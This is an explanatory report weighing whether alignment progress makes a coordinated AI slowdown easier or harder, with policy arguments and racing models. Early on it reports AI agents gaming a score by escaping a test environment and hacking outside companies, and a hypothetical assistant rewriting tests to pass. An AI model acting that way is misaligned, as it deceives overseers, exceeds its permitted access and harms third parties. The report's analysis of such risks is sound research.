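# Does technical alignment progress make a coordinated AI slowdown more or less achievable?

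## What alignment progress and a coordinated slowdown are

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, have two broad ways to lower the risk that it does serious harm. They can make the systems trustworthy, which is the aim of alignment research, or they can agree to build more capable systems more slowly than competition would otherwise push them to. Most people who worry about the risk would like both. It is less clear whether success in alignment research makes an agreement to slow down easier or harder to reach.

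Alignment progress could make a coordinated slowdown either less or more achievable. If AI systems start to behave well, voters, investors and rival governments have less reason to accept a costly limit on them. But the parties to an agreement need ways to check on each other and to decide when the limits can end, and alignment researchers build many of the tools for both. Much of a slowdown's value may also depend on whether alignment researchers can use the time. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

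### Alignment and what its research produces

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The assistant may have had the skill to repair the program, and the programmer may not find out for weeks that it didn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar but far more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

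Alignment research produces three things that matter for a coordinated slowdown. The first is safer methods, such as training that gives a model better aims or restrictions that limit what a badly behaved model can do. The second is better ways to measure how safe a model is, such as tests, audits and tools for inspecting its inner workings. The third is concrete evidence that a particular system is unsafe.

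In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, offers a simple model of how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation helps the developer judge how close the frontier is to the edge of the range.

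Better alignment techniques and a coordinated slowdown are partial substitutes. Developers with better techniques need to slow down less, and may see less point in agreeing to slow down at all. Better risk evaluation is more of a complement to a slowdown, since developers cannot stop short of dangers they cannot detect.

People already use alignment research for both purposes. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites results from an automated auditing tool, Petri, that found less and less misalignment in models over 2025. It also quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who says the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Failures have led others to favour limits. Lawmakers called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State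 Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei gives the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

An audit that measures a model's alignment can also demonstrate danger, if it catches the model deceiving its users. The same audit of a better model would be reassuring. Better measurement can therefore increase or reduce support for limits, depending on what auditors find.

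### What counts as a coordinated slowdown

A coordinated slowdown is an arrangement in which several developers or states advance AI capability more slowly than each would alone. A pause is a slowdown in which capability stops advancing. Pacing, the favoured word of 2026, means slowing capability gains without halting development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a July 2026 employee statement won support partly because of this change in vocabulary and partly because it asked only for preparations. People could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come.

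A slowdown under this definition is relative to the progress that would otherwise happen, which may be very fast. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei reports that this has begun across the industry and is the main reason for a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026. A slowed industry could therefore still advance faster than today's. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

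AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes possible rules for a slowdown. The bluntest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers and none for training. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that used the safety share for capability research would be giving the results to its competitors. The regulator would therefore not have to tell the two kinds of research apart, which the group expects to be very difficult. Another rule would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old in AI research. The group's ideal, if regulators could run it well, is a limit on the risk from each company's operations, as estimated by outside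 assessors. Its illustrative limit is roughly a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month.

Some of these rules depend on alignment research much more than others. An auditor can check how a company divides its computing power without knowing whether its models are aligned, but a ceiling on risk is useless unless somebody can estimate the risk.

### Why holding back alone is costly

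A single developer can always slow down on its own. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a leader that spends its lead on safety work, and a developer that drops out and accepts falling behind. The leader can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and when a developer drops out, the others go on creating the risk. In both cases the cautious developer takes most of the losses in customers, money and influence, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Anthropic has argued that the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use, so a democracy that slows down alone may also let an authoritarian state shape them.

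Carlsmith gives an example of two countries racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Each country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first and 60% if its rival does, so a country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush as well. But if the eventual risk falls to 10% when both hold back, rushing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points of risk. Holding back can then be the better choice, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both rushing and both waiting are stable outcomes. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and many others see in AI, where rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the risk may rush regardless.

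His figures also show how alignment progress could affect the choice between rushing and waiting. Suppose extinction scores 0, a world led by one's own country scores 1, and a shared world scores some value *v* in between. Against a patient rival, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9*v*, so waiting is better if *v* is above about 0.56. If safer methods cut the risk of a lone rush from 50% to 15%, rushing is worth 0.85, and waiting is better only if *v* is above about 0.94. Even if waiting became perfectly safe, *v* would have to exceed 0.85. This is a case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because each step has become less dangerous. Losing the agreement would also do less harm in that world, so it is harder to say whether the change is bad.

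### Three levels of agreement

Companies within one country are the easiest to coordinate, because one government can bind them all. A regulator that doesn't build AI can read a company's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and approve or refuse the next step. Aviation already works roughly this way.

Allied democracies could set common limits, but Amodei argues that if they slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The AI Futures Project is a little more hopeful, because American restraint would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this kind of coordination is not enough to meet the danger, and that the world needs checks that work between rivals who have little trust in each other.

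An agreement between the United States and China is the hardest case. Carlsmith points out that no neutral regulator has authority over both countries. An international body might need to see the methods behind an American model to judge its safety case, and the US government would assume that those secrets would reach China.

### What an agreement needs

An agreement at any level needs four things: willingness to hold back, confidence that others comply, a tolerable cost, and agreed terms for ending.

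Carlsmith calls political will the "most central bottleneck". Researchers can affect it through what they reveal. In a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, a reader recommends demonstrating risks to make people willing to give up more for coordination.

Confidence depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Computing power is easier to monitor than algorithmic progress, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and sit in large, power-hungry data centres, while better algorithms leave much less trace. Carlsmith works from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in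 about four and a half. Automated research could shorten those periods, and a well-enforced pause could lengthen them. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power might hold for a few years but doubts they would last for decades. Amodei wants AI companies to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, much as banks host supervisors. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for such an agreement.

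A slowdown can lose ground to rivals, and it delays the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith roughly calculates when the delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worth it if that lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Rapid alignment progress therefore makes the early years of a slowdown more valuable, but continuing it becomes hard to justify once the risk stops falling.

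The last element of a slowdown is the terms on which it ends. Carlsmith expects fewer parties to accept a regime with no plan for approving further development. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, made a joint halt by companies depend on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Sceptics ask how anyone would know it was safe to resume. One reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* is that developers who never stop face the same question about continuing.

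The table gives hypotheses about how each product of alignment research might affect each need. The evidence may overturn any of them.

| Need | Safer methods | Better measurement | Demonstrations of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to hold back | May hurt: less danger, less reason to wait | Could go either way, depending on the results | May help: a concrete reason to wait |
| Confidence that others comply | May help: AI that parties can trust to assist inspectors | May help: outsiders can check models and training | May help: pressure on companies to admit inspectors |
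| Tolerable cost | May help: safe products stay on sale. May hurt: delay forgoes more | May help: limits can target the dangerous systems | May help: the harm avoided looks larger |
| Agreed terms for ending | May help: developers can meet the standard | May help: evidence that they have met it | May hurt: each new failure postpones the end |

Counting the helpful entries would be misleading, because an agreement can fail if just one need is unmet. If willingness is scarce, safer methods could do more harm than good, even though they make an agreement easier to check and to end. If governments are already willing but cannot verify anything, better measurement may matter most.

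By December 2026, AI capability was advancing fast, alignment was still imperfect, and no binding agreement to slow down existed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Leaders of four major AI developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The United States and China had agreed to "exchange views" and open a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring progress but not on where the limit should lie (Euronews, *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?*, 2026).

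## The arguments on each side and who makes them

Nearly every entry in the table above has defenders, who together make eight main arguments. Three support the view that alignment progress makes a coordinated slowdown harder to achieve, three that it makes one easier, and two that it matters little either way.

### False reassurance

People accept a burdensome limit only while they believe the danger is serious. Alignment research tends to improve visible behaviour, such as how a model acts in daily use and in tests, sooner than it improves things people can't observe, such as how a far more capable model would act when nobody is watching. If both claims are true, support for limits will fall before the danger does. The objection is only to people feeling safer than they are. If new methods really had removed the danger, people would be right to drop the limits.

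In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) applies this argument to a popular plan that would allow a deployment only if outside auditors accept a safety case for it. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on rough judgement, under heavy pressure to let development go on, and he expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The plan could also hide failures, because if regulators block only dangerous deployments, companies have a reason to keep models in-house and away from tasks on which they might misbehave.

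Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei on related grounds. He objects to what he calls the operational excellence theory of alignment, the view that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about more capable systems, each year in which the safeguards work will make his mistaken view look more sensible.

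Paul Christiano, who ran an alignment team at OpenAI until 2021, answered an older version of the complaint in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Critics had said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, hides bad behaviour and so removes the pressure to find deeper fixes. Christiano replied that companies will patch visible problems with whatever methods are available, so withholding a good patch doesn't force anyone to look for something better.

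Events in 2026 suggest that reassurance can also wear off quickly. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a supporter of a pause recalls that AI researchers sounded optimistic about alignment until the Hugging Face attack became public. The mood then changed sharply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said the company might have to pace its development. Relying on incidents for this kind of correction is risky because the next one could do far more harm. Voters may also be slower to change their minds than researchers, who follow such news closely.

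The argument would be stronger if lawmakers softened their proposals after good audit results, even though the auditors still couldn't say how more capable models would behave. If people kept supporting limits through a long run of good results, that would be evidence against it.

### Safer products and the race

A model that does what its users want is a better product. Better products attract money and competitors, and both make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. So alignment researchers may speed up the race they worry about. The longest-running dispute about this is over RLHF.

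In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second predicts they will prefer. Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

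Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that ChatGPT's launch had done as much for AI capability research as roughly $10 billion of investment, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the underlying models had improved a great deal since the public last paid attention. He expected that training on examples of good dialogue instead would have had a very similar effect.

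Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that holding back ChatGPT might have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks.

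Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided a rough test in early 2023. It was aggressive towards users, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the lack of a safety method kept the product from being viable. Christiano, however, had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without. Neither comparison reliably isolates the effect of RLHF, since the systems may have differed in other ways.

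The number of competitors probably matters more to a coordinated slowdown than a few weeks do. Habryka also blamed ChatGPT for an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and every serious competitor is another party an agreement has to bind. But ChatGPT's launch also made many people take AI seriously for the first time. It probably increased both the demand for limits and the resistance to them.

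Researchers could respond by keeping useful alignment work to themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) argues that withholding work causes only a minor delay, because everyone else carries on, and makes alignment research worse by isolating researchers from each other. Christiano compares withholding work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against new ones. One commenter on the essay would rather decide case by case, and sees a clear benefit in withholding ideas that others will need, and will find, on the way to general AI.

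A fair test would compare two equally capable models, one of them better behaved. If customers pay much more for the better-behaved model, and rivals respond by spending more on capability, alignment work is contributing to the race. If ordinary product engineering brings in as much money, alignment researchers bear little of the blame for the race.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy is the main example in two opposed arguments. The hopeful argument is that developers refuse to slow down partly because they expect to lose the race if they are cautious. On this view, a careful company that succeeds commercially weakens that expectation. Its rivals then copy its safety practices, and developers start to think they could slow down without losing.

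In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that after a few such messages about a practice, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

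Critics think the same strategy makes the race respectable. A reputation for safety helps a developer win the talented staff, investors and political goodwill it needs to compete at the frontier, which it can then use to build more capable models faster. Amodei concedes part of this. He argues that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

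Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is not worth it, because even Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can exert the same kind of pressure from second place. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is harsher in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He blames the companies for the race itself, because they stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He finds Anthropic the most striking case because it talked so much about safety.

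The record modestly supports the hopeful argument. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out in *Don’t rely on a race to the top* that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. So rivals do follow, but slowly, and an agreement can fail if one important developer never follows. It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that pressure from regulators could explain why several companies adopted similar frameworks.

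Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use is just as ambiguous. Within days of its stand against the Pentagon, the company's app topped Apple's download charts, so some customers do seem to reward a company for keeping its limits. But the refusal also led to a contracting dispute and a court fight with the US government.

A sacrifice would be more convincing to rivals than a framework is. Westover argues that a promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now, at a real sacrifice, shows that it is serious. By that standard Anthropic's steps are small. In November 2026 it said it would try waiting 14 days before using new models in AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if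 the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. He calls that delay "non-negligible". He is less impressed by a six-week delay to a training run, which in his model holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

If the AI race is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the others do, even small signals of willingness to hold back could matter. Carlsmith notes that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game. Visible signals make it more likely that all sides hold back.

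Critics also have to account for the influence of staff inside these companies. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warned in 2023 that a government pause would become less likely if worried researchers left the leading developers, because outsiders judge the risk partly by how many prominent AI researchers believe in it. The July 2026 employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, fits that warning. It now has 1,386 signatures, and it would carry less weight if the signers had left the industry.

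The practices that rivals copy should help show which argument is right. If rivals adopt demanding practices without being legally required to, and the company that went first keeps its position, that suggests companies can be cautious without falling behind. The critics have the better case if rivals copy only the easy practices while the leader uses its reputation to raise money and speed up.

### A use for the time

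A slowdown is worthwhile only if somebody can use the extra time. To use it, alignment researchers need models that show the dangerous behaviour and methods for studying it. Amodei thinks they had neither in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so he compares studying their alignment risks at that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

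Not everyone would accept his account of 2023. Some people who wanted a pause at the time thought researchers could already learn a great deal from the models they had. A pause could also have given governments time to write laws and companies time to improve their security.

Automated research strengthens the argument. Carlsmith thinks that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and that AI systems will have to do much of the work, though they will need time too. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown, the company said its AI agents were already doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. A month of delay could therefore produce far more alignment research than a month in 2023, if companies assign the agents to alignment and can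 trust the results.

Lifland accepts that time is valuable but doubts that the extra year or two Amodei has in mind would be enough. He thinks the world needs many years of slowdown before the risk becomes very small. Westover estimates that the American lead over China is only several months, so the United States could not gain that much time alone.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the runaway phase of recursive self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place. In their view, a slowdown is therefore useful even if alignment researchers can't finish in that time.

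Amodei's argument is strongest at an intermediate stage of alignment research, because extra time achieves little before researchers have workable methods and is unnecessary once they have solved the problem. Progress should therefore strengthen the case for a slowdown up to some point and weaken it afterwards. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how far away that point is.

If Amodei is right, companies that move staff and computing power into safety work should see less serious misbehaviour in their next models. But time spent on current models is worth less than he thinks if each new generation fails in ways that earlier fixes don't cover.

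### Tests that rivals can trust

The parties to a slowdown have to decide which systems may go ahead, and they will accept a test for this only if they trust its results. If alignment researchers can supply tests that the parties trust, an agreement should be easier to reach.

Pachocki comes close to this argument. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, but that it cannot manage alone and wants international coordination to enforce formal standards.

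Westover thinks good tests would not be enough. He imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Companies that relied on it alone would be like a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff, trusting the brakes to work as fast as expected. Thieves might steal a model that had failed the box's test, or the recipe for it, and deploy it themselves. And if companies stopped only when a model failed the test, the halt could come as a surprise and leave governments too little time to negotiate.

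He would start with rules that need no judgement about alignment, such as a six-month wait before companies use new models in AI research, or a cap on computing power. But he would also seek an international ban lasting until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI". Nobody could recognise that science without good tests, so better tests matter more for ending a slowdown than for starting one.

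Carlsmith observes that a plain halt is simpler to design than a regime that also allows alignment research and approves further steps. But a halt may end sooner than planners expect, and if it can't hold worldwide for long, governments will soon need the more complex regime. Lifland accepts that officials will have to make contested decisions in the meantime. He still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, because he thinks companies can't be trusted to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

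Rivals have some reason to rely on a test if separate teams of assessors reach the same verdict on the same model and that verdict holds up once the model is in use. But if companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, or approved models go on to cause serious incidents, better tests will have done little to support an agreement to slow down.

### A halt regardless of progress

MIRI wants a halt regardless of what alignment researchers achieve in the next few years. In May, MIRI (2026) wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

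Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI will not stop improving at the human level. They expect that systems far above that level will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones, and that building them would be lethal. MIRI's governance team adds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers are "not on track to solve the alignment problem" before superintelligence arrives, and concludes that a halt is the only acceptable way to deal with the risk of misalignment.

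The halt could be long, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. The team thinks the halt would still be needed even if alignment were solved quickly, since governments would still have to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls for a lasting, global and enforceable moratorium, under which governments would monitor and restrict advanced chips, limit the publication of better algorithms and steer key researchers towards safer work.

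MIRI's argument is about whether alignment progress should affect the decision to stop, but progress may well affect that decision anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the published version of the proposal, admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. News about alignment could strengthen or weaken that will. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of a slowdown or pause so that alignment research and society could keep up. MIRI itself made use of this news in *Announcing* (2026), which quoted the statement and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

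Carlsmith disagrees with people who want the AI safety community to give up most technical work and campaign for restraint. He thinks serious alignment research, especially on making automated alignment researchers safe, is worthwhile even for someone who expects the problem to be very hard. His doubts about enforcement are another reason to do alignment research, because if a halt breaks down after a few years, the world will need whatever methods exist by then.

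Experiments on current models can't settle a claim about superhuman ones, but they can provide weak evidence. MIRI's view would look less plausible if alignment methods from one generation kept working, without fixes, on much more capable successors, and more plausible if every large jump in capability broke them.

### Could a pause damage alignment research?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Researchers improve alignment by watching a system misbehave, correcting it and trying again. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Belrose thought people could already align GPT-4 quite well, so researchers would have learned little from more work on it. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose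 systems to experiment on and, in Belrose's view, produced little of value.

Chips would keep improving during a pause. If their value for money kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power after a decade. Developers could advance rapidly as soon as the pause ended, leaving researchers less time to correct mistakes than under steady progress. Belrose also expected some countries to stay out of any pause and the least careful researchers to move there.

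In the comments, critics accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, saying that many supporters saw a pause as a stopgap to give governments time to build institutions. One commenter supported part of Belrose's argument, saying that progress may partly catch up after a temporary slowdown, which would delay powerful AI but shorten the critical period just before it.

Belrose's premise about the models is out of date. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have wasted time, but he sees plenty of misbehaviour to study now. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly distinguishes pacing from a halt. He thinks halting AI and restarting later from a worse position would be a blunder, but pacing lets governments choose a speed and adjust it.

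A slowdown need not reduce the resources for alignment research either. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises safety and other non-capability research from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to serving customers.

More recent objections focus more on politics and on the AI systems themselves. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how its writer grew warier of a pause after talking with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. Antra called the idea of working out a safe transition during a pause a "pipe dream". Antra argued that the rewards for cheating are enormous and that AI, unlike a weapon of mass destruction, is useful to its owner even when kept secret, so a ban on training new models would last three or four years at most before somebody broke it. Antra also argued that politicians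 would find it almost impossible to lift the ban, and that a regime of containment would push AI systems into treating people as adversaries, which might rule out alignment methods that would otherwise have worked.

The writer ended up thinking that a proactive pause was probably neither feasible nor useful, but still hoped for significant slowdowns and treaties by 2028, planned well in advance. Part of the remaining disagreement was about values. Antra sees some good in futures where humans have lost power, while many supporters of a slowdown find those futures unacceptable.

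Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. This does not fully answer antra's worry that some developers would evade a ban and that nobody could repeal it. If both happened, careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. Better verification would make that outcome less likely.

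A delay at a single company would test Belrose's argument on a small scale. OpenAI, for example, paused training on the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Companies that hold a model back could report what their safety teams learned in the meantime. If Belrose is right, the teams should soon run out of useful experiments, but if they keep finding new failures in existing models, alignment researchers would have plenty to do during a slowdown.

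## Models of racing: whether safer technology leads developers to go faster

Many of these arguments depend on risk compensation, meaning how much developers speed up when their technology becomes less dangerous. Economists also call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Offsetting is partial if the risk falls by less than it would have at an unchanged pace, full if the risk stays the same, and more than full if it rises. We can use formal models to identify which conditions lead to each outcome, but not to predict how AI companies will behave.

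### One developer choosing its own pace

A simple example, invented for this report, shows how a safety gain can disappear. A developer chooses a pace *v* between 0 and 1. Profit rises in proportion to the pace, but there is a chance *rv* of a disaster that wipes it out, where *r* measures how dangerous the technology is. The developer's expected payoff is therefore *v*(1 − *rv*).

When *r* is 1, the best pace is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If alignment researchers halve the danger, so that *r* is 0.5, the risk at the old pace would be 25%. But the developer now does best at full speed, which brings the risk back to 50%. Its expected payoff doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, while everyone else exposed to the disaster is no safer. If researchers halve the danger again, the developer can't go any faster, so the risk falls to 25%.

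If a regulator or an agreement caps the pace *v* at 0.5, however, each improvement in safety lowers the risk, as the table shows.

| Danger (*r*) | Pace without a cap | Risk without a cap | Risk with a cap of 0.5 | What the cap costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.3125 |

The cap preserves the benefit of safety research, but the research also gives the developer a growing reason to exceed the cap. When the technology is most dangerous, the developer would choose a pace of 0.5 anyway, so it loses nothing by agreeing to that limit. A limit may therefore be easiest to agree on before research makes the technology safer, though it may be most useful afterward.

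A cap also limits the harm from mistakes. Suppose the developer believes that researchers have halved the danger when *r* is really still 1. Without a cap, it goes at full speed and disaster is certain. With the cap, the same mistake leaves the risk at 50%. Westover and Mowshowitz worry about this kind of false reassurance, which in the example does far more harm than a real improvement that the developer fully offsets by going faster.

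However, full offsetting is a special case that depends on what the developer stands to lose and how much it gains by going faster.

Suppose first that the developer already has a business worth 0.5, which a disaster would destroy. This makes it more careful, and when *r* is 1 it chooses a pace of 0.25, which carries a 25% risk. But when researchers halve the danger, it triples its pace and the risk rises to 37.5%. As the danger falls further, the risk peaks at 40%, when the developer reaches full speed, and returns to 25% only when the danger is a quarter of its original level. A legal duty to pay 0.5 in damages after a disaster would lead to the same choices. So a developer with more to lose never runs more risk than the original one, but a safety gain may lead it to run more risk than it did before.

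Air travel shows how this can happen. If airliners crashed as often as the first aeroplanes did, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying safe enough to be popular, which made more crashes possible. Later improvements saved lives because people had little more to gain by flying recklessly.

Profit can also level off as the developer approaches full speed, as it does if a pace *v* earns *v*(2 − *v*). The risk is then about 42% when *r* is 1, 33% when *r* is 0.5 and 21% when *r* is 0.25. By speeding up, the developer cancels a little over half of the safety gain from the first halving of *r* and about a quarter of the gain from the second.

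In all three versions, a developer can compensate only if safety concerns were holding it back. If AI companies are already going as fast as they can, alignment progress makes them safer without speeding them up. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack suggests that safety concerns hold companies back at times, so there is some room for compensation. There would be much more room under a slowdown that companies were free to leave.

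### Racing against rivals

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to go faster. Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

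A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. When *e* and *μ* both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams have half as much enmity (*e* = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk is zero.

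*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a more recent paper, also finds that the number of competitors matters. In its model, firms racing towards artificial general intelligence divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is split among more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average.

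Armstrong and colleagues treat the available safety methods as fixed. A small extension of their model, which is not in their paper, shows that the kind of alignment progress matters. If better methods halve the time that precautions take, the two bitter rivals facing a 50% risk both take full precautions, and the risk disappears. But better methods could instead make it less dangerous to skip precautions. If a team that takes no precautions has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, rather than a 100% chance, each skipped precaution adds less danger. The teams therefore skip more of them, and the risk rises to 62.5%. If that team's chance of causing a disaster falls to 50%, neither team takes any precautions, and the risk is 50% again. Only improvements beyond that point make the race safer than it was originally.

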